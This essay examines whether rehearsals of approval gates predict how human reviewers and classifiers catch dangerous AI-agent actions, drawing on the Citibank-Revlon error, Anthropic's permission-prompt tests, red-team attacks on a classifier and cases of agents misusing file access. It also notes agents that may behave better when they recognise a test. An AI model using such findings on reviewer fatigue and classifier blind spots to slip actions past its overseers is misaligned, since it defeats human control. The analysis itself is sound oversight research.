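# Do rehearsals of human approval gates predict how they perform under real stakes?

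## What an approval gate is and what it means for a rehearsal to predict it

An approval gate is a step at which a named person must approve an action before it goes ahead. Banks put gates in front of large payments, and software companies now put them in front of commands that AI systems propose to run. The disasters a gate is meant to stop are rare, so an organisation seldom learns from ordinary work how good its gate is. It can learn something sooner by running a rehearsal, in which someone plants dangerous requests where they can do no harm and counts how often the approvers stop them. But the organisation wants to know how often approvers would stop such requests in real work, and the count only shows how often they did so in an exercise.

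In August 2020, an approval gate at Citibank failed under large stakes. The bank was administrative agent for a $1.8 billion loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, so it collected Revlon's payments and passed them on to the lenders. On 11 August it had to send the lenders about $7.8 million in interest. According to the federal appeals court ruling in *Citibank v. Brigade* (Second Circuit, 2022), the easiest way to do this in the bank's loan software was to enter the transaction as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan. Staff then had to divert the principal, about $894 million, to an internal "wash account" so that it never left the bank.

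Citibank's "six-eye" procedure required three people for such a payment: a maker who entered it, a checker who verified it and an approver, in this case a senior manager, who gave final approval. Under the bank's manual, staff had to set three fields to the wash account, but all three people believed one was enough. The maker filled in one field, the checker saw nothing wrong, and the approver replied by email, "Looks good, please proceed. Principal is going to wash." When the checker took the last steps to release the payment, the software displayed a warning that funds would leave the bank, but it did not show the amount. Because the interest did have to leave the bank, the checker clicked yes, which also sent out $894 million of Citibank's own money.

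The checker found the error the next morning in a routine reconciliation. By then Revlon's debt was trading at 20 to 30 cents on the dollar, so lenders who had been repaid in full had a strong reason to keep the money. Managers for about two hundred lenders returned roughly $385 million. Ten other managers refused to return about $500 million. A trial judge sided with them, but the Second Circuit vacated that judgment in September 2022.

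The checker and the approver were the reviewers at this gate, the people who could approve the request, refuse it or escalate it to someone with more authority, skill or resources. The stakes are what is lost, and by whom, if the decision is wrong. Here they were $894 million of the bank's money. A rehearsal is any exercise of a gate in which a wrong decision does no harm, whether or not the reviewer knows it is an exercise.

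Approval gates are a form of human oversight. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue that an overseer needs both the understanding to recognise when to act and the control to do it. Either of Citibank's reviewers could have stopped the payment, but neither recognised the need to. The approver's seniority did not help, because the approver shared the checker's mistake.

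### Gates for AI agents

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that carries out a task by taking actions such as editing files, running commands and submitting jobs to other computers. Most agents can pause before an action and wait for a person to approve or reject it. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a working platform on which agents help scientists run large computations. By default, an agent may read logs and edit files in the user's own project folders without asking. It must ask before it submits any computation. It must also ask before it changes files anywhere else, because a change to its own configuration could alter its permissions. A setting called autopilot removes these approval requests.

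An approval gate needs rules for which actions reach the reviewer. The scheme in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) has one set of rules that blocks dangerous actions and another that lets low-risk actions through. Actions that neither set covers go to a person. The rules sort actions by whether they can be undone and how much damage they could do. They also determine the prevalence at the gate, meaning the share of arriving cases that are dangerous, and therefore the kind of work the reviewer does. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a filter that sends a reviewer five actions a day with one that sends five hundred. Each request uses some of the reviewer's limited attention, so the second filter may not be safer, although most people would say it is. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes the usual result of repeated requests as approval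 fatigue, in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Partly for this reason, some developers have begun to take people out of routine decisions. Since 14 August 2026, new sessions of Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, have by default used an automated classifier instead of asking the user to approve each action on most individual and team plans. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the agent may still ask the user for approval after the classifier blocks something, and manual approval returns after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. People therefore make fewer decisions than before, but those decisions are weightier on average.

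### Catches, misses and thresholds

A reviewer's decision can turn out in four ways.

| | Reviewer stops or escalates | Reviewer approves |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous request | Catch | Miss |
| Harmless request | False alarm | Correct pass |

The catch rate is the share of dangerous requests that the reviewer stops or escalates. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless requests that the reviewer stops or escalates. Measuring either rate requires deciding which requests are dangerous, and reviewers can disagree about that for AI agents. When reviewers labelled 125 agent actions for *Oversight Has a Capacity*, their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Rehearsals usually avoid this problem by planting clearly dangerous requests, which makes scoring easier but leaves out the doubtful cases that make up part of real work.

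A catch rate means little without the false-alarm rate, since a reviewer who refuses every request catches every dangerous one. Signal detection theory, from the psychology of perception, separates a reviewer's sensitivity, which is how well they tell dangerous requests from harmless ones, from their threshold, which is how much suspicion they need before stopping a request. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who look for inaccurate or unfair outputs from AI systems, and the theory fits approval gates equally well.

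Suppose that 1,000 requests reach a gate and 20 of them are dangerous. A reviewer stops 16 of the 20, a catch rate of 80%, and also stops 98 of the 980 harmless ones, a false-alarm rate of 10%. The standard measure of sensitivity is

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. Here d′ is 0.84 − (−1.28), or about 2.1. Now suppose that colleagues complain about the delays, and the reviewer becomes readier to let things through until only 2% of harmless requests are held up. If d′ stays at 2.1, the catch rate falls to about 53%. The reviewer now misses nine dangerous requests instead of four, with exactly the same ability to tell them apart. (The calculation assumes that suspicion follows bell curves of equal width for both kinds of request, which is only roughly true of real people.)

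This matters for rehearsals because a threshold is much easier to change than an ability. A warning, a complaint from a manager or a rumour that a test is under way could each change it within an hour, and the design of the screen can change it too. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) reports that the way an AI system presents its help can shift how much evidence people require before they decide, and that expertise in the subject did not prevent this. If the catch rate is 80% in a rehearsal and 53% in real work, the reviewers may be just as able to spot problems but less ready to say no.

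Citibank's three approvers, by contrast, had close to zero sensitivity to the error in front of them, because the faulty payment looked just like a correct one. More suspicion would have helped only if they had also held up correct payments of the same type. The on-screen warning couldn't separate the two cases either, because a correct payment would also have sent interest out of the bank and so would presumably have triggered the same words.

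### Finding faults, ranking and forecasting

A rehearsal can "work" in three senses. It can expose a fault in the procedure, show which reviewers or gates will do better than others (ranking prediction), or forecast the catch rate in real work (level prediction).

Finding faults is the least demanding use of a rehearsal. If Citibank had run the Revlon transaction once on a test copy of its software, with the same three people and the same one field filled in, the test would have exposed the fault by showing the principal leaving the bank. One failure proves that a fault exists, and it hardly matters whether the staff were relaxed or nervous. However, a procedure may still be faulty even if a rehearsal produces no failures.

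Anthropic's tests of its classifier show that a rehearsal can help repair a gate's faults and still leave its real miss rate unknown. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work and gave Anthropic the ones the classifier missed. Anthropic strengthened the classifier, and Apollo then tested it on new attacks that Anthropic had never seen. It caught about half of those the earlier version had missed. Across both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. This is good evidence that faults were repaired, but Anthropic warns against taking 7% as the miss rate on real traffic, because Apollo built the attacks to find weak points. The gate in this case was a machine, but the same reasoning applies to a person.

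An exercise can also predict how reviewers rank without predicting what share of requests they catch. If three reviewers catch 95%, 90% and 80% of planted requests in an exercise and 60%, 50% and 30% of real ones at work, the exercise predicts their ranking perfectly but their catch rates badly. If a team averages 70% in both settings but different people do well each time, the exercise predicts the team's average but not how its members rank.

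Driving simulator researchers have long debated a similar distinction. A simulator has absolute validity when it gives the same numbers as the road, and relative validity when the numbers differ but a change, such as giving the driver a second task, has a similar effect in both. Absolute validity is close to level prediction. Relative validity is a little less close to ranking, since a simulator can correctly show that a second task makes drivers slower without showing which drivers are slow. Similarly, a rehearsal of an approval gate might identify the better of two screen designs and still be useless for choosing staff.

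Groeger and Murphy (2020), in *Driver performance under simulated and actual driving conditions*, tested whether individual drivers' performance in simulators was related to their performance on real roads. Thirty licensed drivers each drove on real roads for about half an hour beside a professional assessor, who recorded their faults under the rules of the Irish driving test. They also completed seven kinds of task in two simulators, one built around a full-sized car and the other on a desk with three screens. Results from the two simulators largely agreed, and the harder versions of the tasks had the expected effects. But performance in the simulators had little relation to the faults the assessor recorded.

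With only thirty drivers, a correlation weaker than about 0.36 would not reach conventional significance. The assessor also scored different things from the simulators, which measured speed, lane position and reaction time. Noise in the road scores is a less likely explanation, because Groeger and Murphy found the assessor's scoring reliable, meaning that repeated measurements of the same driver agreed. Their result suggests that two rehearsals can agree with each other, and so measure something consistently, without measuring what matters at work.

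Other simulators have done better. Wynne, Beanland and Salmon (2019) collected 44 direct comparisons of simulated and real driving in their *Systematic review of driving simulator validation studies*. The simulator reached absolute or relative validity in about half of the studies, and the results were not valid in a third. More realistic simulators were not reliably more valid, so an organisation has to compare its exercise with real work rather than assume that an expensive, lifelike exercise will forecast better than a cheap one.

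### How many planted requests are enough

Even a rehearsal identical to real work would give an imprecise estimate of a reviewer's miss rate if it included few dangerous requests. Suppose a reviewer catches all 20 planted requests. If the true miss rate is *p*, the chance of this is (1 − *p*)²⁰, which drops to 5% when *p* is about 14%. So a perfect score on 20 requests is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence, with a reviewer who misses about one dangerous request in seven.

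To show a miss rate below 1%, the same calculation requires 299 planted dangerous requests with no misses. (With no misses, dividing 3 by the number of planted requests approximates the upper limit on the miss rate.) If the reviewer misses one, the number needed rises to about 470. If dangerous requests must also be as rare as they are in real work, say one in a thousand, the 299 must be mixed into roughly 299,000 harmless ones. Hardly anyone can run an exercise that large, so designers make dangerous requests far more frequent and accept that the reviewer's task no longer resembles real work.

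Small counts also make rankings unreliable. If two reviewers have true catch rates of 80% and 90%, and each gets 20 planted requests, the weaker reviewer will match or beat the stronger in about one rehearsal in four.

All of these figures assume that the misses are independent, but Citibank's were not. If three reviewers each independently miss one dangerous payment in ten, all three will miss the same one only once in a thousand. If all three hold the same false belief about which fields to fill in, they miss together every time, and the second and third signatures add no protection. Similarly, twenty planted requests that all test the same knowledge provide closer to one trial's worth of evidence than twenty.

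More data reduces only sampling error. A sample as large as the 1,053 paid testers in Anthropic's study of permission prompts is enough to estimate a catch rate to within about two percentage points, but only for the conditions of the study.

### Five ways a rehearsal can differ from real work

Whether a rehearsal's result carries over to real work depends on how much the rehearsal differs from the job. Five differences matter most.

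1. Reviewers know it is a test. In a declared test they have been told. In a blind test they take the planted request for ordinary work. Someone who expects a trap can lower their threshold for an afternoon and catch more without having become any better at telling danger from routine.

2. Danger is more frequent. The reviewer in the earlier example, who caught 80% of dangerous requests with 10% false alarms, was wrong in about six of every seven stops, because only 2% of the requests were dangerous. In a rehearsal where half of them are dangerous, the same reviewer would be right in eight stops out of nine. Saying no is then a much more rewarding habit than it is at work.

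3. Nothing is lost by an error. That goes for both kinds of error. At work a miss may cost $894 million, but a false alarm also has a price, in a delayed client or an irritated superior, and a reviewer who pays neither price may settle on a different threshold.

4. The danger takes a familiar form. Whoever designs an exercise plants the dangers that they have thought of. Citibank's reviewers might well have stopped a payment to an unknown company. What got past them was an ordinary transaction with two fields left unset.

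5. The agent or adversary behaves differently. A real fraudster studies the gate and adapts, while a scripted one follows the script. An AI agent may recognise that it is in a test and act more carefully than it otherwise would. Apollo's attacks differed in the opposite direction: Anthropic describes them as more malicious than anything its model would do unprompted.

These differences can bias a rehearsal's catch rate in either direction. Knowing about the test should raise it, while having no real loss at stake may make reviewers careless and lower it. The two effects can cancel, so a rehearsal can match the real catch rate by accident. The match would then disappear once the organisation changed one of the two conditions, for instance by making the exercise blind.

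## Permission prompts in AI coding agents

In August 2026 Anthropic published the results of a rehearsal of Claude Code's permission prompts, which ask the user to approve a command before it runs. Each of 1,053 paid testers saw one dangerous command planted among the prompts, and the testers caught 13.6% of these commands. A much smaller study of a similar gate, published the same month, reported a catch rate of about 60%. An organisation forecasting its own staff's performance could have used either figure.

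### Anthropic's test of 1,053 people

Anthropic hired the testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated but not on which behaviour, so the exercise fell between a declared test and a blind one. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the prompt could not run the dangerous command.

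Anthropic reports that 143 testers refused the command. The automated classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers and the classifier both rejected 137 commands. The classifier blocked another 800 that testers had approved, and testers refused 6 that the classifier allowed.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
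| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers refused 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, but they would have refused about 16 if they had been equally likely to refuse every command. The commands that got past the classifier were apparently harder for people to catch too, perhaps because they looked less alarming. Adding these testers as a second check after the classifier would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%, although a person who saw just a few prompts a day might read them more carefully than the testers did.

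Each tester met only one planted command, so two explanations remain possible. Every tester may have had roughly a one-in-seven chance of noticing it, or one tester in seven may have read every prompt and been able to catch nearly everything while the rest read nothing. An organisation would try to fix the first problem by redesigning the prompt and the second by choosing its reviewers. A second planted command per tester would have helped to separate the two explanations, since about 2% of testers would catch both under the first and about 14% under the second.

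Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless prompts, so their sensitivity (d′) is also unknown. If they refused 3% of harmless prompts, the rate at which ordinary Claude Code users refuse prompts of all kinds, their d′ would be about 0.8. If they refused 13.6%, it would be zero, and they would have made the 143 catches by chance.

The catch rate also fell with the number of prompts a tester had already seen, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This looks like approval fatigue, which is similar to the alert fatigue caused by computer warnings in hospitals. However, each tester met only one planted command, so the comparison is between different people and is fair only if the command's position in the session was random. Anthropic writes that the swap came "partway through each session" but does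 not say that its position was random. If the swap came after a fixed time, for instance, testers who clicked without reading would have seen more prompts by then, and their catch rate would be lower even if nobody had grown tired.

*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) tracks individual reviewers over time, though they judged finished code changes from AI agents rather than commands. Among reviewers whose approval rate moved by at least five percentage points, 65% came to approve more. Better agents would also earn more approvals, but the paper's analysis of how much effort reviewers put into their comments favours habituation over well-earned trust. This is some evidence of fatigue in real work, but it doesn't show that catch rates fall by two-thirds within a session.

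### From the test to a developer's own code

The testers' catch rate could underestimate that of working developers, because the testers had nothing of their own to lose. Approving a dangerous command in a disposable environment is not clearly a mistake. Some of the 910 testers who approved may have read and understood the command but allowed it anyway, because the worst it could do was wreck a machine set up for the study. A developer who saw the same command aimed at their own database would have a reason to stop. Developers also know their own projects, so a command unrelated to the task should stand out more.

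Users can also intervene outside permission prompts. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, a summary of an Anthropic study of millions of interactions, experienced users approve fewer individual steps but interrupt the agent more often when something seems unusual. A catch rate measured at the prompt doesn't count those interruptions.

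There are also reasons to expect developers to do worse than the testers. The testers knew they were being evaluated, and they had only one session to form a habit, while working developers have months. Dangerous commands probably appear less than once a session in real work, and people miss more targets when targets are rare, an effect best known from airport baggage screening. Dangerous commands in real work also often look routine, whereas the planted ones were clearly dangerous.

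*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files. In one, an agent tried to delete a file named "~" but didn't mark the tilde as an ordinary character, so the computer read it as shorthand for the user's home directory and deleted that instead. The paper also describes an agent that builds a project containing a malicious component. The build script reads the user's login key, but a permission prompt would show only an innocent-looking build command.

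Sometimes the text of a command gives no clue to whether it is harmful. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) tests AI approvers on pairs of tasks with the same request and command, where the command calls a harmful tool in one workspace and a harmless one in the other. Approvers that relied on the text blocked both versions. A person who sees only the command can't tell the two apart either, and Citibank's approvers were in a similar position.

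Higher stakes can only help reviewers who can see some sign of the danger, so forecasting a single catch rate for all dangerous commands makes little sense. Developers working on their own code may well exceed the 13.6% catch rate when the prompt's wording reveals the danger, but reading the prompt more closely won't help when the danger is in files it doesn't show.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, because a low human catch rate supports its decision to make the classifier, called auto mode, the default. It published the figures in the announcement of that decision, where it also credited auto mode with about 25% more submitted code changes among business customers. The announcement does not list the planted commands or say how much experience the testers had with coding agents, so outsiders cannot judge how obvious the danger was. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote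 on his blog the next day that he found the low human catch rate easy to believe but wanted independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about attacks that hide instructions in what an agent reads.

The classifier's 89% depends on the choice of commands too. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that an earlier version missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions that Claude had actually attempted in employees' sessions. With so few cases, the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) stress-tested the classifier on deliberately ambiguous tasks, and it let through some actions it should have stopped. The March article also warns that switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand. This warning is compatible with the August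 result, which concerns typical users, but it suggests that Anthropic would not apply the 13.6% to a careful reviewer.

### What usage data can show about real work

Anthropic also has records of people using the gate under real stakes. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, up from the 93% Anthropic reported in March. The company takes this as a sign that many users approve by reflex.

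A high approval rate may reflect poor review, but good review would also produce one if almost all requests were safe. Suppose 10,000 prompts include 10 dangerous ones, and users reject 300. Those 300 could include all 10 dangerous prompts or none of them. The approval rate is 97% either way, but the catch rate (the share of dangerous prompts rejected) could be 100% or zero. The approval rate limits the catch rate only when dangerous prompts outnumber rejections. If a tenth of all prompts were dangerous, users who rejected 3% of prompts could catch at most 30% of the dangerous ones.

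The classifier's record also shows that a reviewer can approve almost all harmless actions and still be checking them. When Anthropic ran the classifier on 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones, so it approved ordinary work even more often than users do. This comparison is rough because some of those actions would never have produced a prompt.

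Users do reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, which weakens the idea that they click through whatever appears on the screen. But they may reject a plan because it is clumsy or misses the point, and far more than 3% of plans may deserve rejection. Plans and previews of file changes are also the most informative approval screens in use, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), while most prompts show a raw command on a single line. The gap between 39% and 3% therefore reflects the quality of the requests and of the information shown, as well as users' attention.

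Anthropic's data on harm are more relevant to the question. The company examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. An AI model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had requested it. A severity of 7 on the ten-point scale is roughly that of deleting rows from a production database. Harm of at least that severity occurred without an explicit request from the user in 6.3% of the flagged sessions under manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

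We cannot calculate a catch rate from these percentages because they count only the dangerous actions that got through, not the ones users stopped. Manual sessions could contain more harm because people catch fewer dangerous actions than the classifier does. But auto mode was optional at the time, so users may have kept manual approval for riskier work. The pipeline may also flag the two kinds of session at different rates.

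Some of the misses in "manual" sessions may be harmful actions that no person was asked to approve. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and nearly all of those users had rules broad enough to allow almost anything. An organisation with similar rules would overestimate how many harmful actions its gate stops, even if it knew its reviewers' catch rate exactly, because that rate applies only to requests that reach a reviewer.

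The 52 real actions in the March article came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. They can't show how often people catch dangerous actions, because the collection leaves out every dangerous action that went unnoticed.

Researchers could measure the rate directly by planting dangerous requests in ordinary work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* proposes planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the user still catches them, and tracking whether people spend less time on each review while approving just as often. Anthropic's method of changing only the text of a prompt would work well for planting the requests. If developers agreed in advance, researchers could change prompts in the developers' own sessions months later, when they had stopped expecting it.

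### Two rehearsals with higher catch rates

The catch rate of about 60% comes from *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), in which 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven were part of the job, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading the user's bank transactions or buying a $25 lounge pass. The study used no real accounts or money.

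Yan compared three permission systems. In the one closest to Claude Code's manual prompts, 34 participants had to allow or deny every action. They approved 96 of 238 overreach requests (40.3%), for a catch rate of 59.7%, and refused about 6% of the actions the job required. These rates give a d′ of about 1.8, compared with 0.8 for Anthropic's testers under the earlier assumption.

Six of the seven requests had catch rates between 65% and 79%. The seventh, a phone call to the airport to confirm the flight, had a catch rate of 12%, because 30 of the 34 participants approved it. That is lower than the catch rate of Anthropic's testers, but it is hard to say that those 30 people made a mistake, since the call would have done little harm and might have helped. Catch rates therefore varied with what Yan had planted, even though the same people were using the same screen within a few minutes.

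The procedure also gave participants a strong hint. Before the simulated day began, they answered eight questions about what an assistant should do on its own. Five of these described actions that the user "didn't ask" for, including a public post and a look through private messages. Six of the seven overreach requests closely resembled one of these examples, and the exception was the airport call. People probably let that call through mainly because it was harmless, but the questions had also just drawn their attention to actions like the other six.

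*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports a third rehearsal, which shows how much prompt design can matter. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Several steps later, the agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so a reviewer can spot the problem only by knowing what went into the file.

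Eighty unpaid volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four interfaces. Those who saw a conventional prompt with a short description of the action caught 45% of the unsafe requests and refused 8% of the safe ones. The most detailed interface repeated the user's original restriction and showed what the action would do in combination with earlier steps. Volunteers who used it caught 76% of the unsafe requests and refused 14% of the safe ones.

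Part of this improvement came from a lower threshold for refusing requests. If the first group had kept its sensitivity but refused as many safe requests as the last, its catch rate would have risen from 45% to about 57%. The remaining 19 points reflect a better ability to tell the requests apart, with d′ rising from about 1.3 to 1.8. These are rough estimates because each interface had 20 people. The extra information also took time to read, raising the median decision time from 16 seconds to 33. At that rate, a developer who gets 100 prompts a day would spend about 55 minutes on them instead of 27.

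| Rehearsal | Reviewers | Dangerous requests | Catch rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | one per session | 13.6% | not given |
| Yan, approval of every action | 34 people outside software | 7 of 18 | 59.7% | about 6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 20 volunteers | 6 of 12 | 45.0% | 8.3% |
| Hossain and colleagues, fullest prompt | 20 volunteers | 6 of 12 | 75.8% | 14.2% |

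Approval fatigue within a session explains little of the gap between 14% and 60%, because Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% even early in their sessions. Technical skill doesn't explain it either, since the people from outside the software industry did better.

A more likely cause is how the reviewers understood their task. Yan told participants that their job was "to make decisions as it acts, like supervising a new assistant", so approval was the task itself. Anthropic's testers had signed up for a coding study and had to answer each prompt before they could get the next piece of code. Developers at work are in much the same position as Anthropic's testers, which is a reason to take Anthropic's low figure seriously despite the artificial setting.

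The prompts were also worded differently. Yan's described each action in everyday language, including the amount or recipient, and kept the technical name behind an information button. Anthropic's testers had to recognise the danger in a command, which can be harder even for a professional, especially one who is skimming.

Dangerous requests were also far more common in Yan's study, at seven in 18. That may have kept participants alert, but the results from another of Yan's groups cast some doubt on this. For 44 people, an AI model automatically approved eight routine actions and passed on only the ten uncertain ones, including all seven overreach requests. Most of the prompts they saw were therefore overreach, yet their catch rate was 54%, slightly below that of the people who saw everything. They may have taken the model's filtering as an endorsement of the requests it passed on, or the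 difference may be noise.

The remaining group set rules in advance, choosing for each category of action whether the assistant could go ahead, had to ask or must never do it. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the assistant then asked permission to overreach, they approved 67% of the requests, although they saw the same descriptions as the first group. Only requests under an "ask" rule reached them, so the groups are not strictly comparable. Still, they approved each of the seven actions at a higher rate than either of the other groups did. A company that rehearsed one permission system and then deployed another could badly misjudge its catch rate, even with the same staff and the same dangers.

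### What developers say about repeated approval

Many developers' accounts of permission prompts match Anthropic's description of reflexive clicking. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions on permissions. "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests," one interviewee said. Another said the prompts defeated the purpose of using an agent, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". In the survey, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Careful reading was less common among the 16 participants in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), of whom three said they read prompts carefully and 13 used the "Always Allow" button just to make prompts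 go away.

However, people may sensibly give more attention to riskier requests. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% said they checked requests more carefully if they involved writing, deleting or gaining higher privileges. If these reports are accurate, a person's careless approval of routine commands is weak evidence of how they would treat a dangerous one.

There are reasons to be cautious about such answers. Most of Anthropic's testers approved a clearly dangerous command. In the group that set its own rules, Yan found 56 overreach requests of a kind the participant had said the assistant should never carry out. Participants approved 24 of them, less than a quarter of an hour after stating those limits, though some may have had good reasons to reconsider.

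Even people who make an effort can misjudge how well they are checking. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people who oversaw AI agents. The participants ran tests and inspected outputs, but missed silent defects because they never produced the one piece of evidence that would have revealed them. Their confidence stayed level across tasks, although their success at finding defects varied widely. Such reviewers could truthfully say in a survey that they check carefully. Fewer prompts alone would not be enough to help them, because they were already paying attention.

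Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers how often they approved seven types of agent action without close review. The researchers had discarded 251 of 583 submissions because people finished too quickly. For at least one type of action, 64% of the developers said they often approved without a close look. The share was only slightly lower among those who carefully reviewed the agent's code (61%) than among the rest (67%). Careful code review may therefore not predict careful approval of commands, although a company planning a rehearsal might reasonably assume that it does.

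Among developers who had heard of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how often and how long people had used agents.

The two surveys seem to disagree about whether higher stakes make developers more careful, but they could both be right, because one compares the same person in two settings and the other compares different people. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 30.8% said they were more careful at work than on personal projects. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, the 65 developers who worked on safety-critical systems, where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm, reported more approval without close review than other developers did for six of the seven types of action. Someone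 who works on medical software may check prompts more carefully there than on a hobby project, and still approve more without close review than a developer of lower-stakes software.

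## Experiments that change only the stakes, or only the knowledge of being tested

Developers of safety-critical software differ from other developers in more than what they stand to lose, so surveys cannot establish whether higher stakes make reviewers more careful. An experiment can better isolate the effect of one condition by changing only that condition while giving similar people the same task. In the closest examples, which don't involve approval gates, economists and psychologists have changed the stakes of other decisions, and laboratories have compared tests that staff know about with blind ones.

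### A month's income for a right answer

In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues tested whether very large payments would stop people making common errors of reasoning. They had 1,236 university students in Nairobi answer two questions of one kind for no bonus, then two of another kind with a bonus for a correct answer. They randomly assigned each session a bonus of either $1.30, a normal payment for such experiments, or $130, slightly more than the median student's monthly income.

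Most of the questions had a tempting wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, and the bat costs 100 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 shillings, but many people say 10. Another described a disease that 1% of women have and a test that detects 80% of cases but also gives a positive result for 9.6% of healthy women. A woman who tests positive has only about an 8% chance of being ill, but most people guess far higher because they neglect how rare the disease is. A reviewer at a gate where few requests are dangerous has to do the same calculation to decide what a warning means.

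In a third task, people chose which of four cards they needed to turn over to check a rule. In the easier version, the rule was that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 18, and the right choice was to check the beer drinker's age and the 16-year-old's drink.

The $130 bonus led students to spend about 72 seconds (39%) longer on each question than students offered $1.30, but it hardly improved their answers.

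| Task | Correct with $1.30 bonus | Change with $130 bonus | Largest gain the data allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bat-and-ball type | 38% | +9.9 points | 18 points |
| Rare condition, given as probabilities | 11% | −2.7 points | 4 points |
| Rare condition, given as numbers of people | 25% | +7.5 points | 18 points |
| Card rule, abstract | 19% | −4.8 points | 3 points |
| Card rule, drinking age | 59% | +2.8 points | 14 points |

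The last column gives the upper limit of each 95% confidence interval. In a sixth task, students estimated quantities after seeing an arbitrary number, and their estimates shifted toward that number about as much with either bonus.

Only the bat-and-ball questions showed a statistically significant improvement. That result is less firm than it looks, because it is one of six and because Enke and colleagues randomised whole sessions but calculated the margins of error as if they had randomised individual students. It is still plausible, as they argue, that more effort helps someone who would otherwise give the first answer that comes to mind, since a wrong answer to the bat-and-ball question is easy to disprove, but helps much less when someone has the wrong idea of how to solve the problem. Among students with the same bonus, an extra minute was associated with only about one percentage point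 more correct answers.

Specialists had expected bonuses to help more. Enke and colleagues showed 68 people, mostly experimental economists, how students did without a bonus and asked them to predict how students would do with a small bonus and with a large one. On average, they predicted a 25% improvement from no bonus to the small one, and another 25% from small to large. Students spent almost the same time with no bonus as with the small one, which was $1.30. They gave slightly fewer correct answers without a bonus, but the unpaid questions always came first, so the order may explain the difference.

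This suggests that the effect of rehearsing without real stakes depends on why a reviewer would miss a bad request. Citibank's checker and approver believed that one field was enough. A larger personal loss might have made them look at the screen for longer, but they would still have believed that. A tester who skims past an obviously destructive command is more like the student who says the ball costs 10, and real stakes could plausibly help that tester.

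Higher stakes might help by more than the ten points in the table. The students had nothing else to do and averaged at least 99 seconds per question even without a bonus, whereas Anthropic's testers came across the planted command in the middle of a coding task. If someone isn't reading the prompts at all, stakes high enough to make them start could raise their catch rate a great deal, and an experiment on people who were already reading can't measure that gain.

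The bonus also rewarded correct answers but treated misses and false alarms alike. At a gate, a miss usually does much more harm than a false alarm, so real stakes could lower a reviewer's threshold for raising an alarm even if they didn't improve the reviewer's sensitivity.

### Imagined and real shocks

Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, studied a decision with no agreed right answer, where stakes could change what people were willing to do. Each of 192 students came alone into a room with an electroshock machine connected to two cages, one holding five mice and the other holding one. The experimenter said the five mice would receive a very painful but non-lethal shock in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse instead. Another 83 students read a description of the scene and said whether they would press the button.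 The machine never delivered a shock, but the students in the room learned this only afterwards.

Thirty-four percent of the students who only imagined the mice said they would leave the button alone, but 16% of those who faced the cages actually left it alone. An organisation that used the written version as a rehearsal would have expected about twice as many people to do nothing as actually did.

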